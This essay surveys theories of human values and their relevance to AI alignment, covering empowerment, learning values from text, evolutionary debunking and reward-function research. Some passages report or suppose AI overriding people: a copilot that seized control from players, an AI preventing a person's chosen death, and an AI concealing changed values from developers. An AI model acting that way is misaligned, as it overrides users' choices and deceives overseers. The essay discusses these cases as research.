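The result still depends on the list of possible goals. Their axioms treat every listed goal alike, so the prisoner with eight identical cells still ranks above the woman with four friends if the list counts each cell as a separate goal. They suggest taking the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. This would probably remove the identical cells, but only because the models have already learned something about what people value.

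### When people want fewer options

People who give up options by choice, like the tourists in the submarine, are also a problem for Cannell's plan for AI. In *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Du and colleagues tested an AI copilot in a game where players land a spacecraft on the moon. The copilot helped players land at some settings, but when empowerment had too much weight, it overrode them and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places left to go.

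Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew could live for years after landing, landing would leave them with more options than hovering. One of his critics answered that nobody knows how far ahead the AI should look. It may refuse to land if it considers only the next minute, and may never let anyone spend money on a holiday if it considers the next fifty years.

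Cannell also thinks many apparent sacrifices exchange one form of empowerment for another. A submarine trip costs money but gives the traveller knowledge and a story to tell friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception, and he would model such short-term pleasures separately.

The disagreement is sharpest over people who want to die. Cannell argues that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. For example, a happy man might become suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. His earlier self would have wanted someone to prevent this, and he would probably choose to be cured if he could. The argument is strong when an illness causes the wish to die, but it's less convincing for another commenter's example of someone who has lived a full life for 500 years and then decides to die. Cannell conceded that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment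 would never want them to give up.

Ordinary commitments create a similar problem. When the woman promises to cook for her friends on Saturday, she gives up the option of staying in bed, which is why her friends value the promise. An AI that protected all her options would discourage her from making promises. Empowerment may be a reasonable aim for an AI that knows very little about someone, but it is a poor substitute for knowing what they want to commit to.

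### Learning values from human text

Engineers may not need the generators if an AI can learn values from what people have written. Text contains a great deal of evidence about V in the formula V = F(G, E, C, chance), so an AI could learn about V from text without reconstructing F. A language model has to learn something about what people care about to predict how a novel's characters will treat a rude guest or how a newspaper will describe a fraud. Its training text also includes the arguments by which people have changed one another's minds. Some participants in the debate also claim that a model picks up human ways of acting as well as human knowledge. If so, its values should extend to new situations about as well as a person's would.

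Recent studies agree that language models express recognisable human values but disagree about how closely those values match people's. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten leading models with 47 people, using a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 real-life dilemmas. On average, the models' answers were very close to the people's. The choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, while the people differed much more from one another.

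Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a larger comparison. They put about 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten scales, based on Schwartz's values, as the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They then measured the distance between a model and the population of a country. With only one scale, the measure would be

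W² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spread)²

For example, if the averages differ by 0.6 and the standard deviations by 0.2, W² is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and 90% of it comes from the difference in averages.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from every country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in averages. Eleven of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the people of any country. Many large commercial models came closest to a group of about one in ten respondents who put unusual weight on excitement, power and independence.

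The two studies may differ because the 47 people in the smaller one cannot represent the world and may have had more in common with the models than most survey respondents do. In the larger study, the models responded to specially designed scenarios while the people answered an ordinary survey, so some of the distance between them may come from the method. Both studies nevertheless found that models vary much less than people, which suggests that training an AI on many people's text does not automatically preserve their disagreements.

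Zhang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the training used to make models helpful and controllable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that early work of this kind often took a Western cultural perspective. Researchers have since tried to adapt models to other cultures through prompts or additional training on local data. These methods may make a model more representative of a particular place, but someone has to choose the place, just as with the data in Wentworth's plan.

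### Knowing what people value without caring about it

Text is good evidence about what people care about, but a language model can predict it correctly without sharing their concerns. It could therefore represent human values accurately without its behaviour depending on them, just as a fraudster may understand his victims' values and use that knowledge against them.

*Knowing But Not Doing* provides some evidence of a gap between the values models claim and those they act on. Across the ten models, the correlation between questionnaire answers and choices in the dilemmas averaged only 0.32. But it was just 0.41 among the human participants, who presumably did care about many of the things they said they valued, so a weak correlation doesn't show that the models lack values. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle the question, since a model could give matching answers just to appear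 consistent.

A commenter on Wentworth's talk raised a related problem. Almost anything an AI reads or sees contains information about human values, so the commenter thought engineers instead lacked a way to give an AI *any* particular aim. Wentworth considered this the same problem as his own, because information that engineers cannot use to narrow down an AI's behaviour is not yet information about the right thing. Whichever description is better, knowing the generators would help engineers describe what people value more than it would help them make an AI care about it. A human-like reward function is the exception, because its purpose is to make the AI care.

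Even an AI that cares about the right thing at first may go wrong as it learns. When scientists refined the concept of heat and dropped the idea of a vital force, their predictions improved. But an AI that aims to prevent human suffering can't simply drop the concept of suffering when a better theory of the brain has no place for it. It has to decide what its aim means in the new theory. An AI that has learned to make people smile must realise that smiles mattered as a sign of happiness, or it may look for ways to produce smiles without happiness. Observation alone does not settle such decisions. People face them too, and their drives and feelings may keep their values from drifting too far. A list of generators could therefore be useful here, even if text supplies most of the content of an AI's values.

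*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a reason to doubt that AI training will produce human-like concern for others. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, natural selection could favor using one's own mind as a model of someone else's. People imagine themselves in another's place, and this imagining is not fully separate from their own feelings, so they wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. An AI at the start of training feels no pain and has no human-like brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about humans from scratch, as something unlike itself.

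An AI may predict people well without anything like empathy. The supplement compares this to robot arms, which work without the blood that human arms need. The argument also applies to engineers who want to copy Byrnes's social drives, because an AI could learn to recognise stress in others that way only if it had an internal state sufficiently like a person's own stress.

The supplement describes its history of empathy as a guess that is probably simpler than the truth. A supporter of learning from text could reply that a model no longer lacks a human-like template once it has learned to continue the writing of millions of people, and that it may have a general ability to take a person's point of view. But writing "she winced" in the right place is different from having a state that makes another person's pain unwelcome. The argument is a good reason not to expect empathy as a by-product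 of prediction, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't build it in deliberately.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. According to the supplement, Christian universalism, the belief that God made all humans and they are equal before him, played a part in ending most slavery. It's unclear whether people would have reached the same moral view without it. The supplement concludes that engineers cannot simply raise an AI like a child, because culture's effects on people depended on the details of their brains. Another species would have reacted differently to each event, and its later history would have diverged further. This is a reason to look for the generators, as Wentworth proposes, but it also means that a small mistake in the list could have large effects after years of learning.

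### Should an AI revise values because they evolved?

An AI with a successful account of the generators would know why people have their values, and it might take this as a reason to reject some of them. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad explain it with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection gave people certain values because they helped their ancestors reproduce, people may have no reason to think the values are correct.

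One reply is that values, like rules of etiquette, are correct only because people accept them, so their origin cannot discredit them. Dale and Saad think this reply protects values less than it seems to. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might abandon the belief after learning how it evolved and thinking it over. The belief's origin therefore matters if the right values are those that people would hold after informed reflection.

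When evolutionary explanations cast doubt on an AI's values, Dale and Saad want it to revise them too little rather than too much. An AI might reasonably question people's indifference to animals because that indifference comes from a tendency to favour one's own group. But if it applied the same reasoning too widely, it might also stop caring about friendship and family. Responding badly to such arguments could make an otherwise safe AI dangerous, whereas a good response would not fix an AI that was dangerous for other reasons. People can also correct an AI that has kept a mistaken value, provided that it lets them.

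Hiding the arguments from the AI would probably fail. Facts about evolution appear throughout any large body of text, and an AI that noticed their absence might infer that someone had hidden them because they justified a change in its values. Training it to respond to some arguments and ignore others is also risky, because an AI that had changed its values might conceal this until developers released it.

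As a safeguard, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. In one of their suggested tests, researchers would invent evidence of a discreditable evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad, then ask three AIs to vote on killing a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. If each AI had an independent 10% chance of accepting the bad argument, all three would accept it 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If they shared the same weakness and always failed together, the risk would still be 10%.

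The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* made nearly identical choices, which suggests that three ordinary models would be far from independent. Dale and Saad would deliberately make the models differ, for example by training one to reason as a utilitarian and another to defend common-sense morality. This might help, but two models that argue from different moral theories could still accept the same false evidence.

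## Is a short list of generators enough for a general theory of agency?

Engineers who want an AI to share human values only need to know about humans, but a general theory of agency should explain how any agent, such as a person, crow, robot or alien, comes to have goals and how those goals affect what it does. The commenter who thought Wentworth's generators included too little beyond the genes also expected them to be too narrow for a general theory.

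The form of agency is how an agent learns, plans and keeps its choices consistent, while its content is the goals it has. Suppose a woman would pay a pound to swap lemon cake for chocolate, another to swap chocolate for honey, and another to swap honey for lemon. After three swaps she has the cake she started with and three pounds less. A robot with circular preferences about batteries would lose money in the same way, so we can explain what is wrong with such preferences without knowing anything about cake. But we need to know the content to explain why she wants cake at all.

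Human generators inform both form and content. The learning rule L belongs to the form, and other agents may have a similar rule, as squirrels do in Byrnes's account. The reward function r is the starting point for the content, and squirrels have a different one. A list of human drives therefore gives a general theory only one example of r, and the theory still has to explain why agents have the reward functions they do. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that most reinforcement learning research skips this step by assuming that a meaningful reward signal is always available.

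### Choosing a reward function by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a general answer. Imagine trying out every reward function that a particular agent could have. With each one, the agent lives through many different environments and learns to get as much reward as it can. We then measure its fitness, such as how many offspring it leaves. The optimal reward function is the one with which the agent achieves the highest fitness on average:

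r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from r, F is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from r, never directly from F.

The obvious guess is that r should copy F, rewarding the agent exactly when its fitness rises. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The locations of food and water changed from one life to the next, so the agent had to learn where to go.

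The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst does not reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best copy of F also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, since agents penalised too heavily for thirst kept drinking and did not eat often enough.

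In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes and escaped if the agent did not eat it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box than when it was doing anything else. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which an observer might call play. When food appeared, the agent already knew how to reach and open the boxes, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

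Singh, Lewis and colleagues added a more extreme case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird could not see the worm until it got there, and whenever it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. It planned its route from what it had learned, but did not consider where it had just looked. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

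The researchers gave the bird rewards of the form

r = β₁ × eating + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where eating is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action it took two steps ago earns 0.5β₂, and one it took 100 steps ago earns 0.99β₂, so the second term rewards novelty.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
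|---|---|---|---|
| Only for eating | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and starved for most of its life. It would have done better with no goals at all. The most successful bird's reward for novelty was almost seven times as strong as its reward for eating.

### Why human drives may not suit other agents

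The bird's taste for novelty made up for its poor memory. If the corridors join only at their open ends, a bird that remembered which ones it had checked would need about 8.7 steps to find and eat each worm. It could eat about 1,150 worms in the same time, and would need no reward except the one for eating. In the first world, too, a reward only for eating would eventually have led to the best behaviour if the agent had lived long enough and learned well enough. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of rewards for things like play and exploration is to compensate for an agent's limits.

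The best reward function therefore depends on the environments an agent may face and on how well it learns. If either changes, the same drives may become useless or harmful. A thirst penalty would only distract an agent that could eat when thirsty. Human drives presumably suit, at best, creatures with human memories and lifespans in the places where our ancestors lived. An AI that remembers everything or copies itself in a second has different limits, so we could not infer from a list of human drives what it would find rewarding. Even empowerment, which looks useful to almost any agent, depends on what an agent knows about its own abilities.

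The method transfers to other agents better than the list of generators does. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* names three conditions in which searching for a better reward function might help most: when an agent may face many different environments, when its environment changes, and when its life is short. All three apply to humans, but they might not apply to a factory robot that does one job for years, for which a reward for the job itself could be enough.

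The framework has limits as a theory of agency. The researchers searched thousands of reward functions exhaustively, while natural selection works with whatever mutations occur and may not find the best one. They also had to choose F, the measure of fitness. For an animal, F is reproductive success, but a robot has no offspring, so F has to be something else, such as its sales or its designer's approval. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation that comes closer to nature. Agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and each agent's age and energy, rather than a central ranking, determine whether it dies or has a child.

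### When goals and behaviour evolve together

An older simulation also let survival determine its creatures' goals. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) put simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was and never changed during its life, so it served as a set of innate goals. The action network chose the creature's movements and could change through learning. If a step raised the rating from 0.4 to 0.7, the creature became more likely to take that step again.

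The inherited evaluation could be badly wrong. A creature born with a high rating for carnivores would learn to approach them, and would probably die before it had offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with only one of them. But they published no code or statistical tests, and left out many of the settings needed to repeat the experiment.

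In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times. They counted the steps until the last creature died, up to a limit of 2,000.

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
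| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination still survived longest, but only by 61 steps over creatures that learned without inheriting anything shaped by selection. This is weaker support for innate goals than the original result might suggest. However, a run of at most 2,000 steps may give natural selection too little time to improve those goals.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo then replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. With both learning and evolution, these populations survived for 1,277 steps on average, so changing the design of the agents' minds helped more than three times as much as adding evolution to learning. With learning alone, they survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the network populations did with both learning and evolution. A list of goals would leave out this difference in design.

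Learning can also change what later generations inherit. In the Baldwin effect, individuals first survive because they learn a useful behaviour, and selection then favours those born closer to having it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can guide evolution this way only if animals have an innate ability to judge how their actions affect their fitness, and that this ability must evolve along with the behaviours it is used to judge. What is innate and what is learned can therefore change over time, and a list of generators describes what is innate in one species at present.

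### Goals as set points

Juechems and Summerfield doubt that evolution could have fixed the whole reward function in advance. Inherited mechanisms can make food rewarding to a hungry animal. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that an agent keeps track of its present state and the state it wants to reach, called a set point, and that reward is progress from one to the other:

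R = δ(before) − δ(after)

where δ is the distance to the set point. In the simplest version, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a woman is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Her distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A drink that supplies 2 units of water reduces it to √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.61, a reward of 1.39. A snack with 2 units of food would reduce it to √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, a reward of only 0.88, so she drinks. After that, the snack is worth 1.37 and a second drink only 0.61. The value of each thing changes although nobody has changed her reward function.

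Juechems and Summerfield extend this to goals such as financial security, moral worth or a career. A student who wants to become a lawyer picks that goal without comparing every possible future, then studies for her exams because doing so brings her closer to it. The proposal describes the form of goal pursuit and could apply to any agent able to represent a state it wants.

In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. A region at the front of the brain responded to how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. This fits the theory, but people were paid for balance, so the result does not show that they seek it when they aren't paid to.

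Evidence that people work toward targets in ordinary life is mixed. Colin Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that New York taxi drivers tended to stop early on good days, as if they had a daily target. Henry Farber (2015) found that targets played little part in a far larger set of taxi trips. Animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and go on eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people and animals do some things simply because they like them.

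Their theory also has trouble explaining where the set points come from. We can reasonably assume that the set points for food and water are innate, but nobody is born wanting to be a lawyer. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people adopt some goals as means to simpler ones and take others from friends or advertising. They admit that they don't know how goals are computed, and think the process is partly arbitrary.

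Holton, Niv and O'Reilly explain in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* why people keep goals once they have them. Sticking to a goal saves mental effort, protects the goal from distractions and keeps people motivated when no reward is near. A law student can study for years without reconsidering her career every morning. This helps explain how goals affect behaviour, but not why she chose law.

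### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and mislead other squirrels about its stores. This proposal makes the choice of reward seem almost unimportant. The paper suggests that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead a sufficiently good learner to develop intelligence, because in a complex world almost any skill might help it get more pebbles.

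If the thesis is right, the form of agency depends very little on its content, so a list of human drives would do little to explain how intelligence arises. But the thesis is about abilities, not values. A brilliant pebble collector and a brilliant host would both understand hospitality, but only the host would care about it. The thesis also assumes a powerful learner. Rewarding the bird in the corridors for eating was not enough, because the bird could not learn what it needed to know.

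Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that conflicts between goals can't be seen in a single number. A robot that earns a point for each clean room and loses one for each broken vase scores 7 whether it cleans ten rooms and breaks three vases or cleans seven rooms and breaks none. They recommend keeping a separate score for each goal, so that the agent can respond if its users start to care more about vases.

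David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks are impossible to express as a reward that depends only on the agent's present situation and action. For example, suppose a host must bake honey or chocolate cake on Saturday and again on Sunday, and wants to avoid serving the same cake twice. Let a and b be her rewards for honey and chocolate on Saturday, and c and d her rewards for honey and chocolate on Sunday. She needs both a + d and b + c to be greater than both a + c and b + d. But

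(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d)

so no choice of rewards will work. The problem disappears if her situation on Sunday includes a memory of what she baked on Saturday. The reward for novelty in the bird experiment works for the same reason, because it depends on the bird's history. Juechems and Summerfield's formula also produces a single number at each moment, but the agent keeps track of food and water separately. What an agent can want therefore depends partly on what it can remember.

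Byrnes objected to the thesis on other grounds in the essay *Reward Is Not Enough*. If reward trained an agent's beliefs as well as its plans, the agent would learn to believe whatever was pleasant. A woman who dreads her bank balance, for example, would come to believe she was rich. An agent's beliefs therefore need a separate training signal, such as prediction errors. A general theory would then have to include at least two kinds of learning, even if the agent had only one drive.

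### Values that depend on the rest of the mind

All these accounts treat goals, or the rewards that train them, as something we could in principle write down separately from the agent's knowledge and skills. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that human values are not separate in this way. Much of the rest of a person's mind helps make up each value, so no single concept, plan or part of the brain contains it.

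Benson-Tilsen's main example is friendship. A woman notices her friend across a busy street when she would overlook an acquaintance. She does some of the things she is good at even better with this friend, so doing them makes her miss the friend's company. If they drift apart, these habits can bring them together again. Benson-Tilsen asks what would remain of the friendship if somebody deleted everything she knows about her friend. She might still feel a sudden warmth on seeing the friend, who would now be a stranger to her, but it would probably fade because nothing else in her mind would lead her back to the friendship.

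Capgras delusion, an unusual psychiatric condition, provides a partial test of Benson-Tilsen's view that caring about a person depends on links between many abilities. People with the delusion recognise the face of someone close to them but insist that the person is an impostor. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran (1997) described a man who believed this about his parents when he saw them, but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. They suggested that his brain had lost the connection between recognising faces and the feelings that normally go with them. The case supports Benson-Tilsen's view but also suggests a limit, because the man's attachment still worked through his parents' voices after he lost one important link.

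Benson-Tilsen applies the same reasoning to a liking for blueberries. He argues that hands and eyesight play a part in liking blueberries, not only in getting them, because nobody can like blueberries without knowing what they are, and people learn this by handling and looking at them. But he accepts that different, equally versatile hands would do just as well. A general theory would therefore have to include some way of investigating the world, but not hands in particular.

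None of this rules out a short list of generators. What a value consists of is a separate question from what caused it, so a few drives and learning rules could still produce a friendship that involves memory, perception and skill. His view does imply that moving a value from one mind to another is harder, since an engineer who copied only the warm feeling would leave out most of the friendship. It also widens the range of possible causes, because anything that changes how a person notices or remembers a friend may change how much they care.

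Benson-Tilsen is less sure that every possible mind must be like this. A person could write down that someone is a good friend and trust the note later. A more neatly designed mind might keep its values separate from its skills. A general theory has to allow for both kinds of agent.

### Values that extend to new situations

Benson-Tilsen says that the value people place on a parliamentary system of government is not spread through the mind in the same way, and compares it to a table that supports many objects without becoming part of them. People who value parliament want representatives to debate new problems and settle them under agreed rules, but they need not have any view about what the representatives should decide.

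This makes the value hard to describe as a ranking of outcomes. If parliament faces 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible sets of decisions. Someone who cared only about the process would accept any of them if the members had reached it properly. We could work out a ranking afterwards from what parliament decided, but to know it in advance we might have to simulate the debates. Most supporters of parliament also care about some of the results, and would object if it voted to enslave their neighbours.

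A reward function could still express the value, for example by rewarding decisions that win a vote after a debate. This becomes difficult when the world changes in ways the rule doesn't cover. If a new technology gives a private company more power than the government, parliament may keep voting as before while its votes matter less and less. Benson-Tilsen argues that a process value must be able to extend to new technologies, and even to new ways of thinking, or other values will displace it. This argument is about which values last, and a person can still sincerely value a process that is about to become irrelevant.

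When a person's values are open, no list of their sources lets us predict everything she will come to care about. We might know a woman's genes, upbringing and culture perfectly and still not know her view of a technology that nobody has invented, because she intends to form that view by listening to a debate that has not happened. The list can explain why she trusts debate, but the rest of the explanation depends on how the debate goes.

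Some values also create other values. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of someone who concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She had used her voice for talking, and now she cares about singing. If she applies the same idea to her hands or her memory, she may acquire more values. Her belief acts as a generator because it turns facts about her into things she cares about. But she learned it from other people, so a list restricted to what people do not learn would leave it out.
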